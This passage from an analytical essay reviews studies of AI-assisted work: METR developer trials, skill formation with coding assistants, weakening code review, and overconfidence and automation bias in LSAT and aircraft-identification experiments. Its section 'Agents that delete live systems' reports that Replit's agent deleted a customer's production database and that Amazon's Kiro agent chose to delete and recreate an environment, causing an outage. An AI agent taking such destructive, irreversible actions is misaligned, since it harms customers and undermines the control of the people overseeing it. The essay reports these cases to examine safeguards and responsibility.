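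On the jobs that allowed AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in LLM, and models from Anthropic. They could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken | A job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
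| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The slowdown could plausibly be from 2 to 39 per cent, so AI may have slowed the developers only slightly. But even if it was 2 per cent, the estimate they gave afterwards would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

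The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would take longest, as their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, and using it for months barely changed their minds. One reason may be that nobody did the same job both with and without AI. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

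The screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the jobs they knew best, and said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code.

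The programmers were highly skilled, so the Dunning-Kruger effect doesn't explain their error. They knew their code well but had no reliable feedback on how the tool affected their speed. The experts had even less information, and their estimates were less accurate.

### The repeat with newer tools

The slowdown reported in 2025 is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including coding agents, which are LLM systems that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut working time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 per cent for the 47 new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a slowdown of up to 9 per cent, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps.

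The main problem is that the experiment missed many of the people and jobs that AI was likely to help most. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One admitted avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. The recorded times were less reliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

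METR thinks these problems make its estimates too low, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems likely, but the developers' reluctance to give up AI isn't strong evidence for it, because developers in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time. METR did not compare beliefs with measured times in its follow-up, so the follow-up can't show whether developers have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

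### Learning a new library with and without AI

The METR developers already knew their code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what happens when programmers have to learn something new. They recruited 52 people who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. (A library is a package of ready-made code.)

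The participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do and how to find errors in them.

In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the average quiz score was 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without it. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is slightly smaller than the 17-point gap between those averages. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

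The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. They also rated their own learning higher than the AI users rated theirs. So the AI users seem to have had some sense that they were learning less, unlike the METR developers, who didn't notice they were working more slowly.

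Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six ways of working.

| What the participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
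| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no AI, except for the two at the bottom of the table, who scored higher. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, as the BCG consultants did, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

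Other trials found opposite average effects but a similar split between users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without it. The gains were mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Here too, the participants chose how to use the AI.

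Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on one of its fellowships. Anthropic sells Claude, a competitor to GPT-4o that many programmers use, so the finding of harm goes against its commercial interest. The researchers registered their marking scheme in advance and published their notes on the recordings. The remedy calls for more caution, because the experiment did not test the learning modes that Anthropic's summary recommends in its own and other companies' products.

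Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the difference lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people who use them don't have to work out what to ask at each step. That is plausible, but they tested only a chat assistant.

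### A firm that doubled its output

Finding errors matters more as AI writes more of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code.

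| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and put the gain at about 1.5 times. Even that figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

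The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a close reading that found nothing wrong. But the changes were also getting longer, and reviewers probably didn't read twice as many of them just as carefully.

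Human review became rarer across the company because there was too much to read. Automation bias doesn't seem to be the main cause. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. Reviewers also wrote slightly more comments on them and took about 20 per cent longer over them.

### What flat revert rates can show

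At this company, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers who started using AI did not see their own share of reverts go up. If poorly reviewed code were breaking things, developers should have had to undo more of it.

The flat share of reverted changes is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the AI tools had regularly produced code that crashed the product within days, someone would probably have noticed and reverted it. But a revert requires someone to find the fault and decide that removing the change is the best response, so the share excludes undiscovered security holes and faults that developers repair with a new change. Code that works but is hard to understand may cause trouble only when someone has to alter it two years later. Because output rose so much, a flat share still means more reverts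 in total, and the number per developer grew about 1.4 times.

The number of bug fixes per developer grew by about 2.6 times, faster than the 1.8 times for pull requests overall. AI may have let developers clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing new faults in AI-written code. He and his colleagues lacked the records to tell which. They found, however, that after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within two weeks than to open a new feature. That counts somewhat against the explanation that AI-written code introduced new faults, although a colleague could have made the repair, or the fault could have surfaced later.

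The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality. It fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which might mean that reviewers rejected more bad code or that developers abandoned more of their attempts. The rate would also be high if reviewers approved whatever they received.

The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so it isn't typical. But reviewers elsewhere also seem to be paying less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of their early 2024 level on pull requests with no trace of AI, and to 36 per cent on the others. Humans still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the period, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the others.

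### Agents that delete live systems

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the live data for his application. The customer had given the agent work that he could not inspect himself. Replit added safeguards afterwards.

Some of the choices were his. It is fair to expect someone who can't check an agent's work to try the agent first on unimportant data and to keep a separate copy of anything important. But the company that sells the agent, not the customer, decides whether it can reach live data while building or testing something, and whether it must ask for confirmation before deleting anything. A locked database protects customers who can't read the agent's commands, while telling them to review those commands does little. A company that markets an agent to such people should therefore bear most of the responsibility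 when that lock is missing.

A professional engineer has less excuse, but the same question about safeguards arose at Amazon. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud computing arm let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, and a tool that customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Gizmodo adds that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the engineer it was working with reportedly had broader permissions.

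Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent's choice of a drastic remedy also contributed. The term "user error" also fits poorly because Amazon corrected the fault by changing its own procedures, and now requires a second person to review access to production systems. If one engineer's permissions could bypass the usual approvals, whoever designed those permissions is responsible too.

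### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out. A briefing note for a meeting of its retail engineers, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

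Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread too far.

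Other reports of internal documents complicate both accounts. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the note before the meeting. According to NDTV, Treadwell also announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 important systems. That wording covers changes whether or not AI helped to write them. Amazon may have considered a rule about AI and adopted a broader one, or it may be drawing a fine distinction between a new requirement and a temporary practice. The published evidence doesn't settle whether engineers ever had to follow the rule the Financial Times described.

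### Whether the person who signs can find the fault

The reported rule is appealing because a senior engineer is more likely than a junior one to recognise a dangerous change, and because it would make someone with authority responsible for the result. How many faults it would catch depends on how much time senior engineers have and what they know.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests eventually carried the label for AI-written code. In a firm like that, requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes would send them nearly everything that the larger group of junior and mid-level engineers produces, on top of their own work. According to Roytburg, Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, though it is unclear how many were senior engineers. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the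 cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

Seniority doesn't guarantee the right knowledge either. When the engineer followed the outdated wiki, a reviewer could have read the resulting change line by line and found nothing wrong, unless she knew that the wiki no longer described the system. A mid-level engineer on the same team might know that when a senior engineer from another team does not. The METR developers found that AI lacked this kind of unwritten knowledge, and a reviewer who is new to the code lacks it too.

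In open-source projects, the AI-assisted changes that most need careful review may be the least likely to get it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when contributors who did not own any of the code used AI, project members approved their changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core developers. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. However, outside contributors may have taken on smaller and safer jobs, which would need less scrutiny.

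Programmers, unlike lawyers and consultants, can check their work by running it. An automated test passes or fails however convincing the code looks, so it is a more independent check than asking an LLM whether its answer is right. But tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. If an agent misunderstands the job and also writes the tests, the code may pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

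Capable reviewers could also become scarce. Today's senior engineers mostly learned to find errors before AI could do it for them. If juniors hand their coding to AI as the lowest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, fewer of them may be ready to review other people's work in ten years. A quiz on one library is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast, but firms can reduce the risk with little effort by asking juniors to explain a change before anyone approves it.

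An engineer who approves a change she hasn't read deserves some blame, since she could have refused. Refusing is harder at a firm that sets targets for merged pull requests, because each refusal slows her colleagues down and counts against them. A manager who sets such a target without allowing time for review is much like the supervisor who gave the surveyor a quota of eight reports a day. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much code humans review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go out without human review. Deciding this in advance would also make responsibility clearer. A company that chooses to release low-risk changes unread should answer for the faults in them, rather than an engineer who approved changes nobody expected her to read.

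## Who is overconfident with AI: a reasoning test and an aircraft-identification task

The developers who misjudged how AI affected their speed were all experts, so their mistake doesn't show whether novices would have been further off. Kruger and Dunning's findings suggest that they would, because people who lack a skill also have trouble judging it. But Kruger and Dunning's students worked alone. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied how well people judge their own results when they reason with ChatGPT's help, in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*.

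### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

In the first of their two studies, they recruited 246 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools, with ChatGPT-4o open beside the questions. Participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem, and they could use a button to copy the whole problem and paste it into the chat. After each answer they rated how sure they were, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had solved.

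| | Problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People with ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| ChatGPT alone, average of 100 runs | 13.65 |
| 3,543 people in an earlier study, without AI | 9.45 |
| What the people with ChatGPT thought they had scored | 16.50 |
| What they thought ChatGPT would have scored alone | 17.74 |
| What they thought they would have scored without it | 11.61 |

ChatGPT seems to have helped a great deal, although the average user would have scored slightly higher by copying its answers. Users overestimated their scores by about three and a half points. Their average estimate was higher than the best score anyone achieved, which was 16, the score of all 22 people in the top group.

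Participants overrated ChatGPT by about four points and expected it to do better alone than they had done with it. Much of their apparent overconfidence in themselves may therefore have been overconfidence in ChatGPT. Someone who copies answers from a system she believes is right almost 90 per cent of the time will expect a high score.

Many people did work in roughly that way. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used ChatGPT and classed 59 per cent as heavy trusters, who typically pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Another 13 per cent treated it as a partner and wrote things like "we did this". This second group scored about the same as the heavy trusters (13.1 against 13.0) but gave higher estimates of their own scores (18.2 against 16.8). It had only 31 people, so the difference may not mean much.

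Users also had little sense of which answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random from the same user, the user would have been more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Overestimates by score

Fernandes and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by score.

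| Group | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

The lowest "quarter" contains 45 per cent of the sample because so many people had the same score. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, even though the worst performers overestimated their performance the most, which looks like that effect.

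They base this on a statistical model that gives each person a hidden level of skill, θ. Skill sets the chance of solving each problem, which produces the person's actual score. The person's estimate comes from a distorted version of the same skill, (θ + b) / σ. Bias, b, is a shift that applies to everyone and is positive if people overrate themselves. Noise, σ, represents how little people know about their own performance. If σ is 1, estimates rise in step with skill. If it is larger, the division pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong performers too low. By the researchers' definition, the Dunning-Kruger effect requires b above 0 and σ above 1.

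In the model, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI, while b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01 for the people with ChatGPT. Putting these values into the formula gives the estimates that people with different scores would make.

| Actual score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 |

Without AI, the weak performer overestimates by 3 points and the strong one underestimates by 1. With ChatGPT, all three overestimate by between 2 and 3.5 points. So the effect disappeared because strong performers became overconfident too, not because weak performers got better at judging themselves.

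Under the model, the length of the test can explain most of the shrinking gap in the raw figures. Someone who scored 16 out of 20 can overestimate by at most 4 points, so the same bias produces a smaller error near the top. By the formula, the overestimate should fall from 3.3 points in the lowest group to 2.0 in the highest. It actually fell more steeply, from 4.5 to 1.7, but luck could account for the rest.

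### How luck can imitate the Dunning-Kruger effect

Suppose 100 people have the same ability and would each solve 10 of the 20 problems on an ordinary day. On the day of the test, half are lucky and score 12, and half are unlucky and score 8. All of them are slightly optimistic and guess that they scored 12. A researcher who sorts them by score will find that the low scorers overestimated by 4 points and the high scorers were exactly right. Everyone in this example is equally skilled and self-aware, so this pattern alone doesn't show that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill.

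Critics including Gignac and Zajenkowski argue that the Dunning-Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact of this kind. Fernandes and colleagues reply that other researchers have replicated the effect in large samples, including the sample they used for comparison. But a large sample alone does not answer the objection, because sorting people by score also sorts them by luck, however many people there are.

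Better replies separate luck from skill. A researcher can sort people by their score on one test and compare their estimates with their score on another, because people who were unlucky on the first test are no more likely than others to be unlucky on the second. Fernandes and colleagues also allowed for luck by modeling each score as an imperfect sign of hidden skill, and they still found noise well above 1 in the people without AI. Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is especially hard to explain by luck, because only the weak students who received the training lowered their estimates.

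In an interview published by the University of Michigan, David Dunning still defends the Dunning-Kruger effect. He thinks it is most worrying where doing a task and judging the result take the same ability, as in logic. In golf, he can tell when he has played a bad shot because he sees where the ball lands.

The model uses a single noise value for everyone in a group, so it can show that people in general know little about their performance, but it can't show that weak performers know less than strong ones, which is what Kruger and Dunning claimed.

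A score achieved with ChatGPT is also a poor measure of the user's ability. More than half of the participants scored between 14 and 16, close to what ChatGPT would have scored on its own. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled while leaving them unaware of how well they were doing. To find out whether weak reasoners overrate their AI-assisted work more than strong ones do, they would have had to test everyone without AI first, as the researchers did with the BCG consultants.

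### A second study with an unaided group

The first study had no unaided group of its own. The earlier sample had answered the same problems, but other researchers had recruited it at a different time and without the same instructions. If those people happened to be more modest, AI would appear to cause overconfidence even if it did not.

For their second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people, gave half of them ChatGPT and promised everyone an extra 50 pence for an accurate estimate. They analysed the answers of 452.

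| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by almost the same amount, so those who used it were no more overconfident than those who didn't. This contradicts the headline Aalto University used to announce the paper's journal publication, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People with ChatGPT did overestimate their performance, but the study gives no reason to think ChatGPT was the cause. They were also about as good as the unaided group at telling right answers from wrong ones.

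The two groups may not be fully comparable. The researchers excluded 48 people, 43 of them from the group without AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. These people probably cared less about the task, and nobody knows how including them would have affected the average.

The second study is also weaker evidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears with AI. The model's noise estimate was 1.53 for people without AI and 1.13 for people with ChatGPT, but the second value could plausibly be as high as 1.36, so a milder form of the effect may remain. In both groups, the lowest scorers again overestimated by more points than the highest scorers.

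### People who think they understand AI

The participants with ChatGPT also completed an AI literacy questionnaire, rating themselves on 31 statements about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their test scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimates. It had almost no relationship with actual test scores.

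The paper doesn't establish co-author Robin Welsch's claim to Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so they can't know whether the knowledge caused the overconfidence. They also relied on people's ratings of their own AI literacy, and a person who overrates her score on a logic test may well overrate her knowledge of AI too. Fernandes and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations. A quiz on how LLMs work, or a test of whether people can spot LLM errors, might have given a different result.

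Some accounts go further and say that AI reverses the Dunning-Kruger effect, as does the title of Hudson's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Dunning says in his interview that one group of researchers found that the best performers were even more overconfident with AI than the worst. He does not name the study, but if he meant this one, he was mistaken, because the highest scorers overestimated their scores the least. Aalto University describes a reversal among people who considered themselves AI-literate, but they did not score higher than the rest.

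### When the model is nearly always right

GPT-4o solved about 68 per cent of the problems. Current models are much better at reasoning and probably make few errors on questions like these. If a user copied the answers of a model that gets 19 out of 20 right and still believed she had scored 16.5, she would be underconfident, even though she was no better at judging the answers. An overestimate of three or four points therefore partly reflects how good the model was in 2024.

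She would still have to find the one wrong answer. Suppose she checks her 20 answers starting with the one she is least sure of. If her confidence is as poor a guide as it was for the people in these studies, she will have to check about eight on average to find the error. If she checked them in random order, she would need between ten and eleven. A better model would make her more accurate overall, but her doubts would hardly help her find the remaining error. The surveyor whose twelve-page report contains one false sentence about a roof is in much the same position.

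Unlike the LSAT, much professional work has no answer key, so users also have less chance to learn how reliable a new model is.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from an "AI"

The LSAT studies asked people what they believed about their results, while Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, observed whether people changed their answers when a machine gave a different one. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France.

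The participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told them that it came either from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst, who had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers had actually scripted the recommendations and decided at random whether each was right.

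Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot trust it about the right amount. The researchers measured familiarity with AI by whether people had heard about it from friends, family, the news or elsewhere. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, and experience by whether people could code and whether they had used certain applications and recognised them as AI.

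| Chance of changing an answer after AI advice | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory. The percentages come from a statistical model that assumes a curve with a single bend, but the raw figures for the combined measure rise and fall in a similar way. The knowledge curve is less certain at the highest level of knowledge, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign people to learn about AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

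Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. About half of the advice was right, so people who switched more often may have corrected more errors as well as made more. The 29 per cent figure therefore measures willingness to follow the AI, which was highest among moderately familiar people and is not always automation bias. Nothing in the researchers' description of the AI would have led anyone to suspect that its advice was no better than a coin toss.

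The participants did not do much better than chance either. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and a full view of the aircraft, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, where guessing would give 2.5. Many of them therefore had little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They analysed the five easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

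| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the last row are about twice as high because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues adjusted them for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it.

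The cadets' skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. Someone who can recognise the tail of an enemy aircraft has more reason to ignore an AI that contradicts her than someone who is guessing, whatever either knows about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is less likely to explain the whole gap. However, five practice questions with two possible answers each measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of its effect.

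Because the cadets were more skilled, the AI also had more chances to mislead them. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could only change an answer that was already right, and the cadets started with more right answers. If people's first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's, a wider gap than the published one.

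The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots were much more widespread. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take advice from an AI could easily have changed in three years. The cadets were also 72 per cent male, against 43 per cent of the public, and earned a small bonus in a course for taking part. Only 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice just 20 times, so a few more mistakes would have changed their rate noticeably.

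The paper is also inconsistent about how often people changed their answers. Its tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The figures in the text are about half those in the tables, so the researchers may have divided by a different number of rounds, but they do not explain the difference. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

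The results on algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so this would mean people turned down about nine out of ten good recommendations. The figure probably includes rounds in which people did not switch because their first answer already agreed with the AI. If so, the experiment gives no useful estimate of how often either group was too sceptical.

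The best sign that the cadets were judging the advice sensibly is that they changed their answers more often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they had described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Members of the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Skill at recognising aircraft doesn't easily explain this difference between the groups. Training might, or the cadets may simply have read the instructions more carefully.

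It is less clear that knowing about AI protected anyone. On average, the cadets scored higher on the measure of AI background, but in the combined sample, people with higher scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the original survey.

### Overrating oneself and overrating the machine

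The LSAT and aircraft studies seem to disagree about whether knowledge of AI makes people overconfident. They measured different things.

| | Fernandes and colleagues | Horowitz and Kahn |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | ChatGPT-4o, right about 68% of the time | Scripted advice, right about half the time |
| What they measured | What people believed about their own score | Whether people changed an answer |
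| How they measured knowledge of AI | Self-ratings | A quiz, exposure to news and talk about AI, coding and use of applications |
| Result | Higher ratings for technical understanding went with larger overestimates | Willingness to switch rose with AI background, then fell |

Both results could be true, because many people who rate their technical understanding highly may be in the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where they have heard enough about AI to be impressed but have not yet learned where it fails. Neither study can confirm this, since neither used the other's measure.

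Overconfidence can also lead people to rely on AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, describes an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023). Participants who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. This makes sense if people compare the machine with themselves. A surveyor who overrates her own knowledge of damp will delete the tool's correct warnings. If she overrates the tool instead, she will sign its invented sentence about the roof. Telling surveyors to be less confident would not help unless it was clear whether they were overrating themselves or the tool.

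Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 knowledge workers, also in Koch's review, found a similar split. Workers who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported scrutinising it more. The workers described their own behaviour, so the survey can't show how many errors either group caught.

The way an AI presents its answers can raise confidence too. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) varied the explanations that came with an LLM's answers. According to Koch, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They seem to have taken length as a sign of expertise. When BCG consultants questioned GPT-4, it replied with extra data and analysis, which may have had the same effect.

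Koch reports an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the level the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. Explanations can do harm, but in work by von Zahn and colleagues they helped people judge their own knowledge when the explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

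Koch argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is too simple a model for this. He proposes separately tracking the quality of the output, the person's understanding, her opinion of her own ability, and her calibration. A novice who writes an essay without AI usually produces one with visible faults, which give her some idea of her level. With AI, the essay may read like an expert's even though she understands no more than before. If she judges her ability by the essay, she will overrate herself. Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling", where metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

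The distinction is useful, but the evidence that AI makes calibration worse is weaker than Koch suggests. He illustrates the LSAT research with a diagram in which the gap between actual and estimated scores widens with AI. In the second study, which had its own unaided group, the gap did not widen. His formal definition also covers cases where output improves but calibration does not, which better describes what happened.

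### Novices at the task and novices with AI

A novice may be new to the task, new to AI or both. There is no reason to expect a retired judge who has never used a chatbot to make the same mistakes as a student who uses one every day but has never read a contract.

People who are new to a task seem more likely to follow wrong advice. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and the cadets, who were better than the public at recognising aircraft, followed wrong advice less often. People who follow wrong advice are not necessarily overconfident. The participants who were guessing at aircraft may have known they were guessing and followed the AI for that reason. Their employer could still hold them responsible for checking the AI's output, even though they would have had no way to check it.

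There is less support for the idea that AI makes task novices overconfident. The lowest scorers on the LSAT problems overestimated their scores by the most points, but so did the lowest scorers without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, however, the high scorers no longer underrated themselves. This could itself be a problem for a professional team, because a manager might reasonably have expected her best people to be the ones with doubts.

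In the aircraft survey, people who had heard a moderate amount about AI were the most willing to follow it, while those least familiar with it were among the least willing. A short introduction to AI could increase people's trust before they know when to withhold it. This might also explain why the BCG consultants with training in prompting did no better on the Kleding case, but it is a guess, because nobody in the aircraft survey received such an introduction.

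None of these participants were professionals doing their own jobs. Only 13 of the 246 people in the first LSAT study had ever taken the test, and nobody had to answer to a client for the result. A lawyer who works on the same kind of document every week gets some feedback on where an AI tool goes wrong, so she may become better calibrated than people who use it for 40 minutes. But she may also see it succeed so often that she stops checking its output.

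An employer can find out which has happened by giving staff AI-written work that contains known errors and counting how many they catch. Asking staff how well they understand AI would be much cheaper, but in the LSAT studies people's self-ratings had almost no connection with how well they did.

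## Who is blamed and who pays when AI-assisted work goes wrong

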